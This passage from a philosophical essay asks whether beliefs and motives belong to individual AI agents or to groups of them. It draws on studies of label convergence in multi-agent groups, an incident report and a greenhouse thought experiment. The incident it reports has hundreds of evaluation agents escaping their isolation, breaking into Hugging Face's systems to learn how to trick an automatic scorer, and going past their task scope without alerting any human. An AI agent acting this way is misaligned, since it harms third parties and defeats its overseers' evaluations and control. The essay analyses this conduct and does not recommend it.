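So copies of one model can agree without influencing each other, just as two identical clocks show the same time. Bin Tareaf also reports that the result did not reverse in a version of the game that rewarded mismatches. In that version, an agent that wanted points and believed its partner would say A should have avoided A. If these agents kept agreeing even though it earned them fewer points, a habit of giving certain answers explains their behavior better than beliefs about partners.

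These models are much weaker than the leading ones. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, and mixed strong and weak ones in the same group. In one experiment, eight agents ran Opus 5, eight ran Sonnet 5 and eight ran Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, which filled its agents' memories at the start. The prompt did not mention points or agreement. In all seven model families, the groups most often adopted the strongest model's label.

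Minegishi and colleagues explain this by a number *w* for each model, which measures how far its agents exaggerate the majority in their own memories. An agent with *w* = 0 would say each label exactly as often as its memory contains it. If *x*ₖ is label *k*'s share of what the agents say, and *w*ₖ belongs to the model that started with that label, the share changes at the rate

d*x*ₖ/d*τ* = *x*ₖ (*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²)

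where one unit of *τ* is roughly the time an agent takes to replace its whole memory. For three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, the estimates of *w* are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. When each label has a third of the total, *w*ₖ*x*ₖ comes to 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the sum on the right is 1.02. The first two labels therefore grow, the first of them faster, and the third shrinks. The largest Gemma's label won 78 per cent of the trials.

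The estimates come from the runs they are meant to explain, so this is not an independent test. But the explanation has the right form for deciding what to attribute to whom, because it refers only to how each kind of agent responds to its memory and how often the agents say each label. A high *w* means only that an agent follows its own memory more strongly, not that it is more convinced of anything.

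### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages, and many of these then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing impossible tasks, rather than to steal answers.

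The evidence is best for individual agents, because investigators could compare what an agent did with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but went on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Written reasoning may leave out what led to an action, but when it fits the agent's messages and next steps, an interpreter has much the same grounds for attributing a motive as with a person who thinks aloud.

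The agents also seem to have shared a false belief. They had found a way to work out the correct data for any task, and as METR understands it, they could have passed by submitting it. They didn't because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check *how* they had obtained the data. OpenAI had not set up any such check. It is hard to explain why the agents kept working for several more days without attributing this belief to them individually. We have no similar need to attribute it to the crowd as well, since each agent could read the paper or hear about the check from another.

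The evidence for the 700 is more limited. METR had AI agents label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
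| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

"They wanted to understand the scorer" is a fair summary of this sample. But the sample covers one hour, and METR's staff did not have time to check the labels carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, the same model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. Nearly all the other attackers were copies of a single research model. Copies of one model may reason alike whether or not they influence each other, so 700 similar pieces of reasoning are weaker evidence of a common cause here than they would be from 700 strangers.

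The agents often wrote as if the group had a motive of its own, and one told itself, "We should obey collective." But an agent could also write "we" when it meant only itself, for example when noting how much of its own budget remained. Better evidence for a group motive comes from agents that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, though we can explain these sacrifices by what each agent wrote. Some reasoned that the information would help their peers, and some added that they were already very unlikely to succeed at their own tasks.

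The agents' aims also differed. The one that did most to organize the early work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might offer a way to swap the practice programs for easier ones. It apparently lost interest when nobody found any sign of this. Only a quarter of the sample had a similar reason for joining. In another case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset and asked the others to approve or veto it. One agent objected, and the first dropped the idea. The objection of one agent and the compliance of another explain what happened, without the need to attribute a decision to the collective.

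METR thinks the agents together reached goals that none was likely to reach alone. This is a good reason to study them together, as it was with the cockpit. But a group may be able to do something, such as lift a piano, without having a motive to do it.

### The other 500

A statement about "the agents" also obscures the fact that about 500 of them exchanged messages but did not join the attack. This does not show that they had better motives. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined, so no more than 53 stayed out. Most of the 500 must therefore have been agents that were not yet there, had arrived only recently or had already gone. Some had used up their budgets two days earlier and stopped running, so they neither approved of the attack nor objected to it.

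METR found one agent that refused outright because it judged another agent's activity malicious. A second agent continued with the attack but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. So we can't infer whether an agent took part from whether it disapproved, or vice versa. "The agents knew it was wrong" may be true of many of the 700, but that doesn't make it true of the agents that never heard of the plan.

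### A greenhouse that expects frost

Each agent in the incident had a task, some information, a way of making plans and the means to carry them out. Developers can also put each of these in a separate component. Suppose Ines's gardening club automates its greenhouse. A file contains the *goal* of keeping the tomatoes above eight degrees. A program uses thermometers and weather forecasts to keep a *record* of the situation. A language model, the *planner*, receives the goal and the record and returns a plan. A *controller* works the heater and the vents. One evening the record changes to "frost tonight", the planner returns a plan to shut the vents and heat from midnight, and the controller carries it out.

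It is hard to find a component that believes there will be frost. The record contains the information but does nothing with it. The controller would run the heater the same way in July. The goal file corresponds at most to a wish. The planner is the best candidate, because it draws conclusions from the information about frost. But it would produce an equally good plan from a record that Ines had made up for a test. It works out what to do *if* the record is right, just as someone can work out how a burglar would get into her house without expecting a burglary.

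The whole assembly is a better candidate for having the belief. The goal and the entry about frost lead to action only together, like *b* and *d* in the theory of rain and umbrellas, and only the whole assembly has both. It can also gather information and act on it. If the forecast improves at eleven, the record changes and the heater stays off.

The case for attributing a belief to a system is stronger when no component already has that belief. If Ines read the thermometers and wrote the record herself, she would believe that frost was coming, and we would have less need for a second believer to explain the heating. The 700 agents are like a greenhouse staffed entirely by people like Ines. Oddly, there may be a better case that a few programs that believe nothing together make up a believer than that hundreds of agents that each believe something do.

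A component can become a believer too if it takes on more of the work. The planner might notice that the forecast and the thermometer disagree, ask for another reading and refuse to plan until it gets one. It would then have its own aim, to get the temperature right, and a means of pursuing it. But the more it does this, the less the club has separated planning from the other functions.

Components can also belong to more than one assembly. Suppose a skating club uses the same record to decide when to freeze a pond, and its controller floods the ice that same evening. If these systems believe anything, both believe that there will be frost, and a single entry is the core realization of two beliefs. This is another reason not to treat the record as the believer. Both beliefs would still be very limited. The greenhouse system uses the forecast only to protect tomatoes, whereas Ines, hearing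 the same forecast, also wraps her pipes and worries about the drive to work.
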